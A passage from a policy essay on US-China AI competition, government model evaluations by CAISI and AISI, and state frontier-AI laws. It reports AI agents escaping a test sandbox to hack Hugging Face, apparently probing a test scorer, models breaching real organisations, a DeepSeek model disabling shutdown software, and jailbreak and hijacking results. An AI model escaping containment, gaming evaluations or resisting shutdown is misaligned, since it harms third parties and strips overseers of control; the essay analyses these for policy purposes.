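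*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the most ambitious attempt to build AI policy on that shared interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts with what rivals would fear if a country rushed to build superintelligence. The country might succeed and gain lasting dominance over them, or fail and release a system that nobody could control. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they would try to stop the project. They could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally bomb data centres if nothing else worked. A government that expected this would see little point in rushing. In the earlier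 numerical example, the threat of sabotage removes most of the reward for getting ahead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed a secret American crash programme for this reason, though they also wanted the United States to stay competitive and keep advanced chips away from dangerous buyers. To keep the standoff stable, they suggested that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

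The plan's main weakness is that nobody knows exactly when to carry out the threat. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and much of it consists of software improvements made inside companies. A government that waits for proof may act too late, while one that acts on suspicion may attack a nuclear power over an ordinary training run. The threatened country also has strong reasons to hide and protect its data centres, which its rival could easily mistake for a dash to superintelligence.

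Deterrence of this kind would restrain a race without making either side trust the other. It also wouldn't help either government decide what to do about a dangerous model that its own companies had built gradually, in full view. In November 2026, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, said he found it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence far smarter than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

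### What the two governments did

The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. It kept using the language of a contest over the next year and a half, but its export policy was less consistent. In November 2026 China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Selling a rival such a useful chip suggests that winning was not the government's only aim. Defenders of the sales have argued that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so the sales may conflict with that aim less than they seem to.

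Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, acknowledged that China had ordered few H200 chips as it tried to develop its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports new Commerce Department restrictions on Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad. The department issued them on 16 November, three days before President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The timing may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributes the restrictions to divisions within the administration, and they came amid a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy.

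Cooperation was developing over the same months. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two countries held an AI dialogue in September as part of their eighth round of trade talks. Officials presented it as their first, although American and Chinese diplomats had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan.

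When Trump received Xi at the White House later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not fully agree on the dialogue's subject. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, wherever the Chinese one uses "AI".

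Bessent explained the purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. The table lists what followed.

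| Date in November 2026 | Cooperation | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | Washington restricts remote access to advanced chips |
| 19 | Xi asks for joint work on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | China objects to the new chip rule |
| 20 | Bessent reports an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions | Bessent insists that America must stay ahead |
| 27 | Date set for the next AI dialogue | – |

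Xi's remarks come from the Chinese account of the meeting in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The understanding on military decisions is the most interesting result and the hardest to assess. Bessent described it on television, and VOA reports that neither government included it in a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained which operations count as "major" or how anyone would check compliance.

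In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Bessent's version covers many more kinds of military action, but so far it has a weaker basis.

These events count against the strongest form of Sears's argument. Two governments that openly regarded AI as a strategic contest still agreed to discuss its dangers, and Bessent saw no contradiction in doing both. But nothing they had agreed to by late November required either country to slow down or give up an advantage. A hotline benefits both sides, whoever is ahead. Sears's argument is stronger for limits on what each side may build, and neither government had publicly offered any.

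A treasury secretary and a vice-premier, rather than security officials, led the talks as part of a trade negotiation. This gave the subject regular attention from powerful people but tied it to tariffs. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. A quarrel over farm goods or rare minerals could interrupt talks about AI accidents, so the 1972 naval agreement looks like a better model.

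Events also count against Aschenbrenner's hope that a lead would make room for caution. In November, Bessent described the United States as "obviously" ahead and concluded, "We must stay ahead". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins" at a press conference on the day he announced some "joint guardrails". Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force, had already used the security label as a reason not to pause.

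Trump was somewhat open to using America's lead for safety. After the Shenzhen summit he told a reporter that America was leading "by a lot" and that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". That objection doesn't depend on competition with China, so the race can't fully explain American reluctance to regulate.

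### Which came first?

The rivalry is older than the institutes' new names. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose report discussed China at length, finished its work in 2021, and Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In November 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks.

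The American institute therefore adopted language that its government was already using. Britain's experience suggests that this language is not enough to create a race on its own. AISI put "security" in its name and worked with intelligence agencies, but British ministers did not start treating every delay as a victory for Beijing. Andy Burnham's G20 plans for human control of AI would involve China too. The framing seems most dangerous in a country that expects to build the leading models first. Britain has no realistic chance of doing that, so its ministers give up little by being cautious.

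Experiments could help separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the rivalry itself, but there are few. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned American adults to a control group or to read one of three messages about AI and China: an argument for keeping America's lead, a warning about an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. Only the arms-race warning had much effect, and it reduced support for more investment in military AI.

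On average, the respondents leaned towards both investing in military AI and cooperating with China, much as Bessent did eight years later. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about safety tests, and China was a less prominent rival in AI in 2018. Change Research's 2026 poll found that voters supported rules even at some risk to America's lead, but it did not randomly vary the wording. Neither result suggests that race rhetoric easily turns the public against safety. It might work better on officials, who would be held responsible if America lost.

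In the earlier break-even example, the label stopped being worthwhile if its harm to outsiders exceeded 0.14, on a scale where the institute's own work was worth 1. A race between two superpowers could do far more harm than a small testing body could prevent. If the race's total harm on that scale is 10, making it just 1.4% worse would cancel the label's benefits. Renaming one small office probably had a smaller effect than that, but years of advocates telling officials that AI is a matter of national survival could have had a larger one.

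## Whom and what do the evaluations test?

Between June 2025 and August 2026, CAISI published five reports on particular AI models, all Chinese. It also tested American models, apparently far more often, but the public saw very little of that work. The published tests mostly measured what a person could get a model to do, such as attack a network. They hardly covered what a model might do unprompted, such as when AI agents from American companies broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026.

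### Five reports on Chinese models

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study the most capable Chinese models and publish its evaluations. The first report, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

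The differences in security were much larger. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

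Four more reports followed by the end of July 2026.

| Date | Chinese models | American models compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind on hacking and software, close in maths |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
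| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with an American model about six months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Not named | Well behind on hacking |

The later reports were less one-sided. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI's model scored 93.1% on one set of maths problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but it scored 40% on one set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also asked the model politically sensitive questions in several languages. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English.

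GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did fairly well on security. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and none succeeded. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to develop an attack when CAISI's request didn't mention a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models did.

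CAISI and AISI finished the Kimi K3 report within a week of the model's release. Besides the browser test, they had the model attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the leading American models completed 28.5, according to NIST. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which suggests it could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without help.

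The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, during the White House's halt on publishing, which evidently allowed some reports on Chinese models. But none of the three reports from 2026 included results on censorship, which is consistent with Ro Khanna's complaint in August.

### How fair were the comparisons?

In its 2025 report, CAISI compared DeepSeek's performance with that of the best American model. For price, it chose a different American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best, and found that the American model cost 35% less on average. Each comparison is reasonable, since a buyer wants to know the price of similar products. But a reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that one American product was both much better and cheaper.

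NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) compares V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed much worse than V4 Pro or cost much more per token (the unit of text for which developers charge). Excluding the expensive models makes the American side look as competitive on price as possible, yet V4 Pro was still cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI could have left this result out if it had wanted only to flatter American companies.

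The report's best-known claim, that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, depends on a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, choosing the values that best fit the results. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is then:

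p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

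V4 Pro's performance relative to American models varied widely by subject, which a single score doesn't show. It solved 96% or 97% of the problems on three maths tests, about as many as the American models. It did much worse than GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges (32% against 71%), a private programming test (44% against 78%) and puzzles that test abstract reasoning (46% against 79%). CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, and a different mix would have produced a different lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with American models only two months old.

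The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticised the result because CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between the two countries, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. It added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

CAISI had partly answered this kind of criticism in its report. It had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have chosen tests afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad, though the original set could still have favoured American models. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. Outsiders can't check the private programming test that CAISI wrote, although keeping it secret prevents developers from training on it.

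The report's text claims only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, which is compatible with a steady gap. AISI made a slightly different comparison. According to The Decoder, it estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

The security results need more caution than the capability scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers but reached the American ones through online services. The GLM-5.2 report warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might have given different results, especially on safeguards. In the safeguards tests, CAISI left on the extra filters that American companies put around their models, so it compared GLM-5.2 without such filters to American models with them. This comparison is realistic for a criminal, who can download GLM-5.2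 and run it without filters, but less useful to a business that pays Z.ai for access.

### The reports on American models in 2024

The American institute's first published reports covered American models. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later they released one of OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before their public release and given the developers the findings.

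NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. It outscored the best comparison model at improving other AI systems, averaging 57% against 48%. The American testers got past its safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and the British testers could do so routinely.

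The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used these results to argue for higher standards. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the group wrote that the results showed "significant shortcomings" and raised alarming questions about AI safety. It could base its criticism of an American company on a government's test results, something that became much harder to do after June 2025.

The o1 report had less to criticise and did not cover safeguards. OpenAI's model solved 45% of the same hacking challenges, including three about cryptography that no comparison model had solved. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and CISA assisted with the hacking tests, and the institute still published a summary of the results. But the British institute kept its biology findings private in both reports.

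All the comparison models in 2024 were American too. The institutes said they included them only to judge how much a new model added to what earlier ones could do. In the later reports, CAISI used American models mainly to measure how far ahead the United States was.

### Tested or published?

The table counts reports mainly about one developer's models, based on the publications that NIST listed up to August 2026.

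| Period | Reports on American models | Reports on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| June 2025 to mid-August 2026 | 0 | 5 |

A looser definition would change the totals slightly. The count leaves out a joint pilot exercise from late 2024 because NIST described its purpose as learning how to test models together rather than producing new results. It also leaves out a post about CAISI's work with American developers, which NIST introduced as a description of collaboration.

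When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, it gave a figure of more than 40 completed evaluations. This seems to mean evaluations under CAISI's agreements with developers, all of them American. If so, and if the total includes the tests from 2024, the public has seen dedicated reports on at most two of these evaluations, or about 5%. The true proportion is uncertain because NIST did not define an evaluation, and a single model could account for several.

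A few more results on American models became public as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report gave scores on the browser-attack test of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. Six days later, the Kimi K3 report gave an average of 76.2% for the leading American models but did not name them. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, so the method or the test runs probably differed a little. That difference is too small to explain the higher American average, which suggests that CAISI was by then testing stronger American models than the ones it had named.

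These scores show how capable an American model is, but they don't reveal a particular company's failings the way the 2024 report on Claude did. CAISI also publishes them only when it has a Chinese model to compare.

This imbalance has innocent explanations. The Action Plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI could also test the later Chinese models without asking permission, because their developers let anyone download them. It gets access to most leading American models through voluntary agreements, which a company might abandon after an embarrassing report. But the need for permission doesn't fully explain the imbalance, because OpenAI's gpt-oss is also free to download, and CAISI used it as a baseline in 2025 without giving it a report of its own.

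Chinese models also need outside testing. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and to just nine of those by the day of release. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. But Z.ai had published nothing about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's report gave the model's users information they could not get from the company.

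CAISI also tested American models, so critics who say that evaluations under the security label were aimed at adversaries are right only about the evaluations it published. An American developer could still learn about a weakness from CAISI and fix it. American customers and journalists had to rely on the companies themselves or on AISI, a British agency that was their best official source on American models.

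### What a hacking test leaves out

In the published reports, the subjects of the tests changed less than the nationality of the models. The tests covered biology, hacking and software in 2024 and again in the GLM-5.2 report. Neither 2024 report included a test of whether a model would resist its operators, although the tests of AI development have some bearing on loss of control, because a system that can improve AI may be harder to supervise. The institutes had "safety" in their names but had published few tests of loss of control.

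Most of the later tests assume that somebody else is the source of the danger.

| Test | Assumed source of the danger |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability | A person who directs the model |
| Jailbreaks | A user who gets round its restrictions |
| Agent hijacking | An outsider who plants instructions |
| Censorship and propaganda | A foreign government |
| Unauthorised action or resistance to shutdown | The AI system itself |

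The published findings from CAISI's five reports cover the first four rows but not the last. A Chinese group showed in October 2026 that the last row can be tested too. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in The Straits Times, describes 34 evaluations that Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, reports running on a new DeepSeek model through the company's public service. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of the tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

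Fangcun had no special access and no money from DeepSeek. CAISI had experienced testers and hosted DeepSeek's earlier models on its own servers, so it could probably have run similar tests, and it may have done so privately.

The White House's testing framework of August 2026 was narrower than CAISI's own work. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity assessments that measure the offensive abilities of advanced models before their wider release. The full document is secret and could contain more. But the June order that required the framework defined the models it covers by their hacking ability, so it seems fairly clear that the main purpose is to test that ability.

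Hacking ability matters for loss of control because an agent that cannot break into a computer is much easier to contain than one that can. A developer could use a test of that ability to judge how strong its defences must be. But the test measures only whether a model can hack, not how often it will do so without permission.

A test of hacking ability would give the same score to two models that each succeed in 90% of the break-ins they attempt, even if one attempts unauthorised break-ins far more often. Suppose Model A attempts one once in every 10,000 tasks and Model B once in every 100. Over 10,000 tasks, Model A would break in about once and Model B about 90 times.

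The rules for choosing models could make this worse. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that the government would review only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). He specifically excluded small updates to existing models. A small update could make a model much more likely to ignore instructions without changing its hacking ability, and on Sacks's account the government would not review it.

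Existing proposals to improve the evaluation framework would still leave it measuring hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a "covered" model and applies it. The organisation wants federally funded research centres to check the standards and NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. Both changes would probably make the framework more credible.

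### Agents that broke into real organisations

In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, the company's AI agents escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published that month, described their aim as stealing the answers to the test. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

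Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). AISI's incident, in which agents attacked real people, came to light the same week. Some of those agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express.

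Policies aimed at foreign adversaries would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. As Chatham House pointed out, an American company had run the model in an American data centre on American chips. Banning Chinese models would have made no difference. The new review period would not have helped either, because it was voluntary and applied to models approaching release, while the attack took place during private research.

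Chatham House concluded that Washington and Beijing were both arguing mostly about who should have advanced AI and paying too little attention to what the systems could do. This criticism applies well to American policy in July, but less well to what followed. The September accord and October's guidance on rogue agents were voluntary, but they show that officials could treat a domestic company's system as a source of danger.

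The incidents were easier for security agencies to understand because they looked like cyberattacks. Hugging Face had an intruder on its servers, and its defenders had much the same job whether the intruder was a spy or somebody else's software. In other forms of loss of control, an AI system might quietly distort the results of safety research, or hide an ability from its developers, without breaking into anything. A security agency would be less likely to notice, and its usual methods for identifying an attacker would be of little use.

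How much this gap matters depends on how much of the danger someone thinks comes from loss of control. The earlier break-even example assumed that the label preserved 60% of the work's value. That would be true, for example, if misuse and loss of control had equal weight and the label preserved 90% of the work on misuse and 30% of the work on loss of control. If loss of control has 70% of the weight instead, the label preserves 48% of the value. Its score is then 0.90 × 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.33, below the 0.40 for an institute that keeps its old name.

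The 30% figure may be too pessimistic, and it would be wrong for Britain, where AISI continued its research on loss of control after the renaming. The calculation may also overstate the label's harm to the American institute's work. The institute's reports under the old name did not test whether models resist their operators either, so it had little published work on loss of control to lose.

### When the government restricted Anthropic

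The American government used security powers against a domestic developer in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Lutnick sent its chief executive, Dario Amodei, an export order that barred foreign users. In response, the company switched both models off for everyone.

The administration feared that the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, its specific concern was a jailbreak that bypassed a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws for attackers. Anthropic replied that the jailbroken model had found only "minor" flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. It accepted that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It warned that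 orders like this one, if applied widely, could practically halt the release of new frontier models.

The Brennan Center notes that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order under its power over exports of sensitive technology, before the new classified tests could have begun. The order did not come from the testing process that Trump had set up ten days earlier.

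This episode is the best evidence against the claim that a security framing leaves domestic companies alone. A letter about foreigners took a leading model off the market almost at once, which no American safety test had ever done. The episode also suggests that the voluntary framework may not be the government's most powerful tool, because a company that declines a review could still receive an export order.

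But the legal basis was who had access to the models. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving American citizens, any of whom might have used the same jailbreak. It is also unclear whether an export order would apply to an agent that attacked another American company during an internal test.

Lutnick lifted the order after nearly three weeks, and by late July AISI, a foreign government agency, was testing Mythos 5.

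## Could another label have done as well?

By the end of 2026, three American states had passed laws that treat catastrophic AI risk as a matter of public safety and transparency. All three laws place binding duties on American developers, which years of national-security argument in Washington had not produced. But no state has anything like CAISI's testers or their access to federal secrets. A second alternative is for an institute to keep the security label while the law limits the damage the label can do.

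### Public safety in three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before and then convened a working group on frontier models. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* presents SB 53 as an attempt to write those recommendations into law.

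Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and publicly post a report before they release a new frontier model. They must also send risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to BillTrack50, the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which have 15 days to report an incident.

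SB 53 requires companies' frameworks to address loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Risk assessments must also cover a company's internal use of its models, according to the official digest on CalMatters. The federal review of June 2026 covered neither loss of control nor internal use. Internal use would include the kind of test from which agents broke into Hugging Face, though a written summary might not have stopped them.

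New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state senate by 52 to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to the blog anintent (2026), citing NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois also requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

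| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies publish | A safety framework and reports on new models | Much the same | Much the same |
| What they report to the state | Critical incidents within 15 days, and assessments of catastrophic risk | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Significant safety incidents |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
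| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |

Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers will write a separate safety framework for the other 47 states, so the three have in effect set a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

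### Can Washington remove the state laws?

The White House has been trying to stop states from regulating AI since December 2025, when Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws, writing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, then at the White House, complained that fifty sets of rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

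Talk of a race with China therefore served as an argument against the state laws, including those on catastrophic risk. Advocates who described AI to Washington as a strategic contest may have made that argument easier to believe. But Sacks also complained about the burden on innovation, and would probably have opposed the laws even if China had no AI industry.

By late November the campaign had not overturned any of the three frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the campaign had relied mainly on an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Congress had refused to help in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

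Pressure from Washington has worked on weaker targets. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with an added plan for protecting children. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Even from a Republican, an appeal to public safety and child protection did no more to overcome this administration's opposition than the word "safety" had.

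Congress is the larger danger, because a federal statute can override a state one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets.

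The FRONTIER Act would replace much of what it removed with similar federal duties. In November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Consumer protection at the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the commission then subpoenaed the two companies for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material. The commission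 also reportedly planned to question their top executives.

The FTC can demand evidence that CAISI can only request, and its investigations can end in civil penalties. It opened its investigation into AI safety under a president who called warnings about AI a "HOAX" in September, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). So a hostile administration tolerated scrutiny of American developers under a label other than security. But the FTC is an old agency with powers set by statute, so its investigation doesn't show that Lutnick would have kept a small new institute devoted to protecting consumers.

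Consumer law is also an awkward tool for catastrophic risk. It mostly works after something has gone wrong, and a company that accurately described a dangerous model would be hard to accuse of deception. As of 1 October, the FTC had announced neither a violation nor any enforcement (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In July, the commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's.

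### What these routes cannot test

The state laws mostly require companies to describe and follow their own plans. An Illinois auditor checks compliance, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. California's emergency office receives risk assessments but has no nuclear weapons scientists to help judge them. Hiring private experts would not solve this. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, judged that the private sector lacked both the national-security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage these risks in the national interest.

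The gap is serious for nuclear weapons and for some work on biology and hacking. It matters much less for loss of control, because testing whether a model resists shutdown requires no classified information. A state could pay for work like Fangcun AI's on American models, though none of the three laws sets up a laboratory to do it.

In the earlier break-even example, the security label scored 0.44. Suppose the state laws have an 80% chance of lasting but achieve only half of what federal testing could. They would score 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, slightly below the security label. If they achieved 60%, they would score 0.48, which is above it. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and the choice is partly artificial because a country can have both. SB 53 and CAISI's testing agreements were both in operation in 2026. Fiefia, who opposes broad federal pre-emption, still thinks catastrophic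 risks that cross state lines are a job for the federal government, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### Keeping the label and adding safeguards

An institute could keep its security mandate and still be answerable to the public. It would stay in a civilian department, with a classified annex for the tests that need one. It would publish its criteria and results unless it had a specific reason to redact them. It would also have independent experts check its work, report regularly to the legislature, and have a written duty to test domestic models for loss of control.

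No proposal contains all of this. Egan and colleagues wanted the government to make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund it adequately. Congress would protect whistleblowers and receive regular reports from a working group on AI and national security. The White House science office, working with CAISI, would prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and tests of dangerous capabilities, in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. After an incident, a standing process would review what had gone wrong.

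The CNAS proposals would mainly have improved accountability. A civilian lead agency might have kept control of the decisions that CAISI lost in June 2026, and compulsory tests would have covered domestic developers that declined to cooperate. But none of the numbered recommendations requires anyone to publish a test result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the old safety institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency either.

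In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists made two narrower proposals for repairing the June order. The Defense Department would choose the federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that check the testing standards. NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA before publishing its criteria for "trusted partners". Agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision.

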